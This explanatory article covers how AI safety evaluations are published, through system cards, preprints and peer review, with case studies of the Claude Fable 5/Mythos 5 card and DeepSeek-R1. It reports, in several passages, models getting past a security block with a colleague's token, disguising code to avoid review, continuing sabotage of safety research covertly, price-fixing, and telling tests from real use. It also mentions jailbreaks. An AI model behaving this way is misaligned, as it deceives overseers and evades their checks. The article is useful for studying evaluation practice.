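# How AI safety evaluations are published: summary cards, peer review, and the release of code and protocols

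## What a safety evaluation consists of and how its results are published

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to, or whether its safeguards hold. AI companies run these tests before they release a model and report most of the results in a system card (some developers call it a model card), a document published with the model that summarises its tests, risks and safeguards. Companies may give few details of how they reached those results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and without those details outsiders have little to check.

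Bodies outside the companies also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most capable models, sometimes before release. Its nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), CAISI tests general skills such as software engineering, as well as cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

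### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a company's computer network without human help. The evaluator builds 100 small simulated networks, each with a hidden file that the model must find and copy. The final report may give a single number, such as 20%, that depends on at least eight choices.

The evaluator has to settle which model is under test, and a name often doesn't identify it precisely enough. AISI received two checkpoints (snapshots from different points in development) of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer one was the first model to finish both of AISI's simulated networks from start to end. The state of the safeguards matters just as much, because a model that refuses to attack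 anything scores zero, however skilled it is. An evaluator measuring what the model is capable of will switch the refusals off, while one measuring what an ordinary customer could do with it will leave them on. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to record which they did and why. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from ten members including the UK, the US and the EU.

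The tasks have to resemble the danger in question and be new to the model. If their solutions are in the training data, the model's score can be inflated, a problem evaluators call contamination. For example, if solutions to 30 of the 100 networks were on the web when the developer gathered its training data, a model that can solve one network in five without having seen the solution might score 44%, by recalling 30 solutions and solving 14 of the other 70 networks.

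Elicitation is the effort to get the model's best performance, and the harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Both can change a score substantially. One simple setting is the budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model tested completed *The Last Ones*, AISI's 32-step network attack, on fewer than 30 million tokens. Human experts would need about 20 hours for the same attack. The page also estimates that the longest cyber task the best current models can complete with 80% reliability rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget goes from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. A larger budget doesn't help on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual allowance.

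The clearest recent case of a harness effect comes from outside safety testing. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games run by the ARC Prize Foundation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, in which the model carries forward notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. News coverage then compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, and admits that the outlet had printed the mismatched comparison itself. The gap on the standard harness is still large, at 62.7% against 7.8%, but readers could not have worked it out from the two headline numbers alone.

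The opposite danger is trying so many prompts that the final one suits only these particular tasks. The International Network's remedy is to tune the prompt on one part of the task set and report the score from a separate part that nobody looked at during tuning.

The number of attempts needs some arithmetic. Say the model gets five tries at each network and each try succeeds with probability *p* = 0.2, independently of the others. The average over all tries is 20%. Another common measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of *k* tries succeeds:

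pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For five tries that comes to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the evaluator requires success in most of the tries (three or more out of five), the figure is about 6%. All three figures describe the same model and the same runs, and the right one depends on the question. Pass@k is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, but not to a company that wants a dependable assistant. Results also depend on what the model learns between tries. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers, sometimes telling them whether the last answer was correct and sometimes not. That feedback made the most difference on a set of expert questions and a set of software repairs, where the model could use it to keep searching.

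Evaluators must then decide how to score the model. In the imaginary test, a program can check whether the model copied the file. Another AI model often grades written answers, and the International Network wants human graders to check a sample of its grades. Evaluators also choose whether to give partial credit. A model that completes 22 of the 32 steps of *The Last Ones* scores 69% if the grader counts steps and zero if only the finished attack counts. Models also sometimes score without doing the task, for instance by using a solution file left in the test environment.

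A human comparison helps readers interpret the score. A score of 20% is alarming if skilled people break into 25% of these networks in a working day, but much less so if they break into all of them in a morning. The threshold is the score that requires a response, such as tighter security or a delayed release. If the threshold is 50%, the imaginary model is well below it on its average score but above it on pass@5. The protocol, or written procedure, should therefore fix the counting rule before the first run.

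The last step is the statistical analysis. If a model solves 20 of 100 tasks, with one try at each, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is roughly 13% to 29%. If it solves two of ten, the rate is still 20%, but the interval is about 6% to 51%. When a model solves nearly every task, the results put almost no upper limit on its estimated ability. In a May 2026 analysis, AISI reported very wide upper error bars for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because both succeeded almost every time on its longest cyber tasks. A better analysis can get more information from the same runs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical models to estimate how difficult each task is and where the variation in scores comes from. This requires item-level results, meaning the outcome of every attempt at every task, rather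 than just an average.

There is still no agreement on how many of these parts a report should describe. When NIST introduced its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in January 2026, it wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### From the model card to the long system card

Safety evaluation results are usually published in a model card, which began as a much shorter document. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model should come with a record of one to two pages. They suggested nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data, metrics and ethical considerations. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed on darker-skinned women, and the documentation had not warned buyers, so they wanted the card to break results down by groups such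 as age, sex and skin type. One of their two sample cards covered a model that detects smiles.

The term "system card" came into use a few years later for documents about a whole product, which may contain several models plus filters and other software. Meta introduced one in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), when it wanted to explain recommendation and ranking to users. OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL·E 2 the same year and one for GPT-4 in March 2023, according to *System cards go hard*, a blog post by the software vendor Promptfoo that leaves open who was first. A footnote in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* credits the earlier ideas of model cards and system cards. The two labels have since become less distinct. The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) notes that "system card" can refer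 to a product's architecture at one company and to a family of models at another.

Some cards also grew longer. The programmer Simon Willison counted 120 pages in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, nearly three times as many as in its predecessor (Willison, 2025, in *System Card*). The card for Claude Mythos Preview has 244 pages, according to an online guide to it called *Overview*. But *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, lists a 17-page Google card with two pages on safety evaluations, eight on the gravest risks and half a page on outside testing.

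*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) observes that the original template has no dedicated place for safety tests and no instruction for developers to link each score to the prompts and metric behind it.

### Five forms of publication

A developer or an outside evaluator can publish a result in several ways. The table lists them from least to most open and describes what is usual, though individual documents vary a lot.

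| Form | Who writes it | Who checks it before publication | What it usually contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in a system card or launch post | The developer | The developer's own staff | The score, perhaps next to an older model's |
| A longer technical report | The developer or an independent evaluator | Colleagues, and sometimes the company whose model it covers | Tasks in outline, main settings, some examples and error bars |
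| A preprint (a paper that its authors post themselves) | Researchers at companies, institutes or universities | The authors and their employers | The method in full, often with prompts and settings in an appendix |
| A peer-reviewed paper | The same people | Independent specialists whom a journal or conference chooses | The same, after revisions that the reviewers asked for |
| A full release | Whoever ran the evaluation | Nobody has to; anybody can afterwards | Tasks, prompts, harness, grader, protocol, item-level results and analysis code |

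On the launch page *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes a new test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%. From that sentence alone, a reader can't tell how many tasks there were, how many attempts each model got, who or what judged the outcomes, or whether Astra also ran without production safeguards. The number of cases matters because zero out of 20 is much weaker evidence that Astra stays within scope than zero out of 2,000.

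Even a 244-page card may give a single sentence to the test that a particular reader cares about, which is why researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, examined how verifiable the claims in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were. A company's internal checks also miss errors. The day after Anthropic published its Mythos Preview *System Card* (2026), it added a list of corrections. The company had attributed a quotation to the wrong model, and it revised its account of an outside group's findings to match that group's latest report.

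McFadyen and colleagues' study is a typical preprint. It lists the models, token limits, number of runs and grader for each of seven test sets, and includes the prompt that asks a model to try again. Preprints often become peer-reviewed papers. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, posted theirs in October 2018 and presented it at a conference in January 2019. Reviewers can demand missing details and object to conclusions, but they normally work from the manuscript and seldom rerun the experiment.

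### Independence, peer review and openness

When people call a result "verified", they often conflate three properties: independence, which concerns who did the testing; peer review, which concerns who examined the report; and openness, which concerns what was released. A result can have one of these properties without the others.

The 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra has independence alone. ARC Prize ran the test rather than OpenAI and published the score on its own website, without a journal's reviewers. It came from a "semi-private" set of games, so the public can't run it again. (ARC Prize does open up other material. With *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* it released its analysis software and linked to replays of the models' public demonstration games.)

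OLMo 2, an openly released language model, was evaluated openly but not independently. Its developers tested it themselves and put their evaluation code in a public repository, and Dhar and colleagues found no outside risk assessment. The developers were less open about the safety results. They reported only an average over six safety datasets, so readers could not tell how the model did on, say, toxic language. Peer review does not guarantee openness or independence either, since a company can publish its own tests in a peer-reviewed journal without releasing the tasks.

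Evaluators also vary in how independent they are. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it said in a disclosure quoted by NPR that its access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them. Some of its staff also have close personal ties to people at the companies. It seems reasonable to trust an evaluator more for disclosing such ties, although disclosure doesn't remove them.

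### Reproduction and replication

An outsider can check a result by reproducing it, which means getting the same result from the same data and code, or by replicating it, which means testing the same claim with newly collected data.

In the imaginary evaluation, the data are 500 rows, each recording whether one of five tries on one of 100 networks succeeded. With those rows and the analysis code, anyone can recompute the 20% in minutes, and see that pass@5 would have given 67%, without using the model. To replicate the finding, they have to run the model again, which requires the protocol, the harness, the tasks (or new ones like them) and access to the same version of the model.

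That last condition is harder to meet than it looks because, the International Network warns, a model's answers vary even with its randomness setting at zero, and different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The Network asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, provider, exact code version and all settings. Without this record, an outsider who gets 12% where the developer got 20% has no good way to tell whether the developer made a mistake or they tested slightly different things.

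A successful reproduction can also confirm a wrong result. If the model got its 20% by finding a solution file in the test environment, recalculating the score from the 500 rows will give 20% every time. Rerunning the model on the same faulty networks may well give 20% too. To find the fault, somebody has to read the logs of what the model did or build new networks without the file.

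## What outsiders could check in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card of more than 300 pages for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model in two forms. Fable 5 is on general release, but classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects, and either block them or pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic provides Mythos 5, without the relevant classifiers, to a small number of vetted partners. According to the system card, Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside testers for some.

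Two of the card's results concern misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what users or the developer want. Anthropic produced the first and AISI produced the second.

### Anthropic's automated audit

Anthropic gave the first result in one sentence of the launch announcement, writing that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour, which includes deceiving users and helping them do harm, was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8.

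That sentence is based on a test that AI models conduct on each other. Anthropic's staff wrote most of the test's roughly 1,450 scenarios. An "investigator" model acts out each scenario with Mythos 5. It plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A "judge" model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on several dozen dimensions. Two different investigators work through all the scenarios, so each model under test goes through about 2,900 investigations. Some scenarios continue real coding sessions from inside Anthropic, including 86 that offered good opportunities to subvert the company and its safety work.

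The card names the investigators and the judge and defines each dimension in a sentence, but it omits the scenarios, the judge's full instructions and nearly all the transcripts. Its two appendices contain results from interviews about the model's welfare and a list of websites to block during a general-knowledge test. The description of the method doesn't mention any human check of the judge's scores. Even someone who had the scenarios would struggle to repeat the audit, because one investigator was a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and the other was Mythos 5 itself.

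The launch announcement also doesn't fully match the card. The judge scores every transcript on every dimension, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for harmful sexual content. The averages therefore depend heavily on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic concludes in the card that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. That supports the announcement's "similar to Opus 4.8" much better than its "low". Anthropic also reports in the card's executive summary that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, a comparison that the launch sentence omits.

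Outsiders can run a smaller version of the audit using Petri, a similar package that Anthropic released with public scenarios. The non-profit Meridian Labs now maintains it. Meridian and AISI ran Petri on Mythos 5 and on other companies' models, with judges from three developers. Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best score on nearly all six measures.

Anyone can run Petri, but it's a weaker test than Anthropic's internal one. It has no real tools or sessions to draw on, which Anthropic says makes it especially hard for the investigator to create realistic scenarios. It also has fewer scenarios, but the card is inconsistent about how many. The text puts the Petri set at about a quarter of the internal set's 1,450 scenarios, while a caption gives 173, which is closer to an eighth. One of those figures is probably out of date or counts something else.

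### AISI's test of research sabotage

AISI tested whether Mythos 5 would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research agent inside an AI company. The model never did so when AISI simply gave it the work. AISI then gave it a prefill, an invented transcript in which it was already partway through an act of sabotage. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In the cases where it continued and the transcript included reasoning, its reasoning disagreed with its visible output 69% of the time, which AISI treats as covert behaviour.

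Anthropic printed these conclusions in AISI's own words, along with the reservations that a model may never encounter such a history in real use and that every model could tell AISI's tests from real use when asked to. AISI still considered the 14% noteworthy. For example, a model might misread the user's intentions and begin something harmful, and a model with this weakness would be more likely to continue once the intentions became clear.

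The card gives the comparison models, the amount of reasoning and the randomness setting. It links to a research paper, but its own account of the test omits the prefilled transcripts, their number, the rule for deciding that a model had "actively continued", and error bars.

Readers can estimate the minimum number of runs from the percentages. Opus 4.7 behaved covertly in 15% of the cases that AISI counted, so there were at least 13 cases, the smallest number that can give 15% after rounding (two out of 13). Those cases all come from the 1% of runs in which Opus 4.7 carried on. A share that rounds to 1% is below 1.5%, so the total must be at least 13 ÷ 0.015, or about 870 runs. If Mythos 5 had as many runs, the 95% confidence interval around its 14% would be about 12% to 16%, well above the 2% for Mythos Preview.

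That calculation assumes simple proportions and independent runs. If AISI drew all 870 runs from a couple of dozen transcripts, the evidence would be much weaker.

| Part of the evaluation | Anthropic's automated audit | AISI's test with prefilled sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Final version of Mythos 5 | Pre-release checkpoint of Mythos 5 |
| Tasks | About 1,450 scenarios, described in general terms; list missing | Described in general terms; transcripts and their number missing |
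| Elicitation and harness | Investigators named, with a list of what they can do | Main settings stated; methods for making the test realistic rely on non-public access |
| Attempts | Two investigations per scenario | Missing |
| Scoring | AI judge named, dimensions defined; full instructions missing | Missing |
| Threshold | None | None |
| Statistics | Averages with 95% confidence intervals; no item-level results | Percentages only |
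| Could an outsider rerun it? | No, but Petri is a smaller public version | No, but an outsider could build a similar test |

AISI's finding is much less prominent than Anthropic's. The executive summary describes Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but does not mention that the two models' rates in one of those tests were 14% and 1%.

### Testing the public model instead

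An outsider who can't repeat the original test can still run a new one on Fable 5, though the classifiers complicate this. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user is notified. The programming interface (API), which most evaluators use, returns a refusal by default. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators had to choose between trying to measure Fable 5 alone and measuring what a customer would get, including refusals and substitutions. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, so a published score for "Fable 5" may include answers from Opus 4.8.

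For a while, outsiders could not test either model. A US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign staff, and Simula reports that the company complied by shutting both down worldwide.

*CAREBench* (2026), an outside test of risks to children, shows what evaluators can learn from the public model. Fable 5 failed 2.3% of the prompts, the lowest rate of any model tested, compared with 21.7% for GPT-5.5 and 31.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one prompt, a user had suicidal thoughts at three in the morning and called the model their only support. Fable 5 recognised the crisis but then gave a long guide to coping.

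In the card, Anthropic reports some regressions in how the model handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement in some areas of child safety. This is compatible with the *CAREBench* results, since a model can do worse than its predecessor on one set of prompts and still lead its rivals on another. *CAREBench* can't confirm Anthropic's figures, but it gives parents and schools independent evidence about the model available to them.

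Outsiders can't always tell which version of a public model to test. OpenAI's GPT-5 card reports safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers choose between dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the card doesn't specify which dated version produced the scores.

### Simula's review of the card

*The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis*, a review by Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre assessed Anthropic's reporting and did not test the models.

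Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, according to Simula's summary. Some depended on Anthropic's internal harnesses or proprietary methods, and others on large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer. The two alignment tests have some of the same problems. Anthropic's audit used an internal model as an investigator, and AISI's methods for making its tests realistic needed token probabilities that only Anthropic could supply.

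The reviewers' sharper criticism was about presentation. They thought the card reported declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. They gave three examples, and the criticism fits some of them better than others:

- AISI's sabotage result fits it best, because the executive summary leaves it out altogether.
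- On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, the executive summary puts Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests. In other words, it did worse than one of them. The next sentence announces the best result yet on an outside benchmark.
- On self-harm the criticism is harder to sustain. The executive summary mentions the regressions openly, and then says that changes to the instructions in Anthropic's own app largely dealt with them. A business that builds its own product on the API doesn't automatically get those instructions.

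Simula's summary describes Mythos 5 as about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. That is the ratio to Mythos Preview, while the ratio to either Opus model is 14. The summary also doesn't mention that the figure comes only from the test with prefilled sabotage, or that Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research without the prefill.

Simula also objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying users. This safeguard appears to be the original limit on work that would speed up the development of rival AI systems. Anthropic revised the card two days after publication because it now sent requests for such work to an Opus model and notified the user.

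Simula found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about contamination and about how its model compared with others. But the reviewers noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. They found similar reproducibility problems in the other companies' cards, and comparable safety regressions in the documentation for GPT-5.5. Simula's summary includes no response from Anthropic.

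### Audits of many documents

Simula's findings match those of broader audits, although each audit measures something slightly different. In *From Claim to Check*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Chaudhury used a six-field rubric to judge whether a reader could validate each claim using only what the developer had released with it. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, passed. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the protocol, and no access to the setting where the developer ran the evaluation. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and with so few claims the 21% is a rough estimate.

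In a much larger study, *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used software to look for missing information in about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They checked the results against a reporting template they built from recommendations in 52 papers, which is separate from the similarly named template by Dhar and colleagues. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the randomness setting or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside body had reported the same kind of result, the outside bodies had filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers had filled in none.

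Reuel and colleagues also found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. I think this is the most worrying of these figures, because it suggests that a second measurement, which hardly ever exists, would often change the score.

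Most of these benchmarks measure general ability, so the percentages can't be used to judge safety tests. The study also counts what reached shared databases, so a setting printed only in a PDF could count as missing. Michael Riegler, who led Simula's review, is one of the study's many co-authors, so the study and the review aren't wholly independent.

Outsiders may still be able to test a claim that they can't verify from documents. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) identified 56 safety claims in selected sections of the cards for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Outsiders could test 29 of them, or 52%, just by sending prompts to the model. The share was higher for Opus 4.8 (20 of 31) than for GPT-5.5 (9 of 25). Some of the other 27 claims concerned a component or configuration that customers never encounter on its own.

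The researchers then ran such tests. Opus 4.8 refused 94 of 97 prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 93. When the researchers varied the prompts, their software flagged 126 possible cases in which Opus 4.8 switched from refusing to complying, and 186 for GPT-5.5. Outsiders can't use a test like this to check whether a developer reported its own score correctly, but they can use it to show that the behaviour behind a good score is fragile, which might matter more to a customer.

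### The case for system cards

A card's great advantage is that it comes out with the model, when customers are deciding whether to use it. Anthropic published the safety results for Mythos 5 at launch, while its launch announcement promised to publish one of the model's scientific results "in the coming months".

A card can also cover far more subjects than a typical paper. This one covers a range that few journals would publish together, including biological weapons, hacking, eating disorders, political bias and price-fixing. A researcher studying any one of these subjects at least learns that a test exists and roughly what the result was.

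Some of the findings are embarrassing for Anthropic. During the automated audit, the company's security settings blocked Mythos 5 from using a tool. The model found a colleague's access token, wrote in its reasoning that using it was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway. In another case, it tried to present its code as written by a human to avoid a second review.

Andon Labs, an outside tester, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business against other models. Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing, which it had described as unethical and illegal. Anthropic could have summarised this as "some overeager behaviour in simulations".

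No journal had asked for these disclosures, but they may not have been entirely voluntary, because Anthropic engages outside evaluators under its Frontier Compliance Framework, a formal set of commitments on severe risks.

A system card can explain decisions as well as report scores. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from four companies and favours those that let a reader trace the reasoning from a measured ability to the decision to release. One example is the card for Claude Opus 4, which explains that Anthropic applied stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with dangerous weapons. Readers can disagree with that decision because the card gives the reasoning. Samadi adds that length can make a document harder to follow, which is a reasonable concern for a card of more than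 300 pages.

### What an audit of documents cannot show

Auditors who read a card are grading the developer's description of a test. They can give a badly designed test full marks because it is described thoroughly, or fail a sound one because the developer kept the details private.

The card's description of a test can also be wrong. On 25 June Anthropic corrected the card's account of BenchCAD, a capability test. The card had described a change to the grading that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the tests behind the published scores. An auditor who checked whether the card described the grading would have found that it did, and only someone with access to the runs could have noticed the mistake.

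A reader also can't tell whether the model behaved well because it knew it was being tested. AISI gave Mythos 5 pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one a synthetic imitation, and asked which was which. The model was right 84% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 4.8 and 72% for Mythos Preview. AISI said it therefore couldn't be confident that good results in its tests would carry over to real use. Publishing more documentation would not remove this limit.

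The overall risk rating is even harder to check, because it rests on judgement and can't be worked out from the scores in the June card. The executive summary originally put the model's alignment risk at "low", until Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match the rest of the card. In the card for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

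Evidence from outside the card can help critics test its claims. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up research. In the June card, the company concluded that this threshold didn't apply, arguing that it had seen no sustained doubling in its own pace of progress because of AI. It reached the same conclusion when it released a later model, Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had just estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in ability. The objection doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, but readers with only the card would have had no second estimate to compare with the company's.

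## What peer review changed in the DeepSeek-R1 paper

Readers of a system card can only work with what the developer chose to print, but a journal's reviewers can ask for more and can advise the editor to reject the paper if they don't get it. DeepSeek-R1 shows how much difference that makes. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, and described the model in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The journal Nature published a revised version on 17 September. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of a story by Nature's own news team.

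### How a journal reviews a paper

An editor first decides whether a submission is worth reviewing, and journals like Nature turn most papers away at this point. If the paper gets through, the editor picks a few specialists who had no part in the work. They are usually unpaid and anonymous. Each reads the manuscript and writes a report with questions, objections and a recommendation. The authors then revise the paper and answer the reports point by point, and the reviewers comment on the new version. This can take several rounds. The reviewers only advise, and the editor makes the final decision.

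DeepSeek chose to publish the reviewers' reports on its paper and its replies to them. Nature had given authors this option since 2020. Nature (2025) announced on 16 June that it would publish the reports and replies with every accepted paper submitted from that day on, but DeepSeek had submitted its paper earlier.

### What the reviewers asked about

DeepSeek's preprint gave R1's scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but no results from safety tests. According to *Bring us your LLMs*, a Nature editorial that accompanied the paper, the reviewers objected to the lack of information about safety testing. For example, the preprint didn't estimate how easily somebody could build an unsafe model on top of R1.

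DeepSeek responded with a safety report of about 11 pages in the supplement to the published paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The report covers a good deal, but it does not estimate how easily R1 could become unsafe, which was the example the reviewers gave. DeepSeek would have had to retrain R1 on harmful material and measure how quickly its refusals disappeared. The gap is serious because anyone can download and modify the model.

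The reviewers also asked about contamination. DeepSeek said it had removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its solution. This filter removed about six million texts from the mathematics data alone. DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that the filter would miss paraphrased questions, so benchmarks from before 2024 may be contaminated. It gives this warning when discussing general benchmarks, but four of the six public safety benchmarks it used also date from 2022 or 2023.

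A better check uses questions that didn't exist when the model was trained. DeepSeek gave R1 the 2025 edition of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. R1 solved 75% of it, compared with 79.8% of the 2024 edition. That difference is less than one question on the 15-question 2025 exam, so R1's mathematical ability is evidently not just memory. DeepSeek ran no equivalent check with new safety questions from outside the company.

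DeepSeek disclosed less about the training data. It described the number and type of examples used to turn its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, into R1, and published a sample. It said it had trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but it didn't release that data or list the sources.

This left one accusation hard to settle. Media reports in January had suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that its web data contained text generated by them. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the reviewers, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure the denial was true. He found it plausible because other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's published training method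 and got strong results without OpenAI's outputs.

The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, has since quoted the supplement's account of V3-Base's data. It also quotes a DeepSeek policy page about proprietary datasets licensed from other companies, which are missing from the supplement's description of V3-Base. DeepSeek may have used the licensed data for other models, but nobody outside the company can tell without a list of sources.

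### The safety tests DeepSeek added

Most of the safety tests compare the R1 model that people download with the version on DeepSeek's own service, which has a risk-control system. That system first checks each user's question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3, an older model, with a prompt that sets out 11 safety standards. V3's assessment determines whether the service withdraws the answer. DeepSeek published the whole prompt but not the keywords. Many developers reveal less than this about their filters.

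R1 with risk control averaged 95.0% on the six public benchmarks, where higher is safer, slightly above OpenAI's o1 (93.6%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (94.6%). Without risk control, R1's average fell to 85.9%. The whole drop came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where its score fell from 89.3% to 35.0%.

DeepSeek attributed R1's poor result on HarmBench to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of *What a Wonderful World*. Those questions can explain only part of the result. Copyright accounts for 100 of HarmBench's 400 text prompts. If DeepSeek used the standard set and R1 failed every copyright question, those failures would account for 25 of the 65 percentage points it lost. At least 40 would have to come from other kinds of harm. The score rose to 58.0% when DeepSeek hid the chain of thought, so some of the failures came from R1's visible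 reasoning.

These scores also may not be directly comparable with other HarmBench results, because DeepSeek found the benchmark's usual grader unreliable and replaced it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

DeepSeek then wrote its own test of 1,120 questions, made up of 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects, from gambling to family ethics, and their English translations. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or refused. DeepSeek reports that these labels matched those of human graders on more than 95% of a sample, but doesn't give the sample's size. To test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek randomly combined the same questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

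| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, without risk control | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| R1, without risk control | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1, with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

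The 85.9% is the most important number in the safety report. By September 2025 people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, and those copies don't include DeepSeek's risk control. DeepSeek advises developers to add a similar system, but someone who wants harmful answers won't.

Risk control also has a drawback, which is that it raised R1's refusal rate on direct questions from 5.6% to 27.3%. Even DeepSeek prefers a safe and informative answer to a refusal.

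The last test used 9,330 questions in 50 languages. R1 scored 74.2% without risk control, close to GPT-4o's 75.2%, and 85.9% with it. DeepSeek concluded from the 74.2% score that the downloadable R1 has "a moderate level of safety standard". But a safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none, so a model that refused every question would score 80%, above GPT-4o and above R1 without risk control. R1 also did much worse than GPT-4o under jailbreaks, giving unsafe answers almost three times as often.

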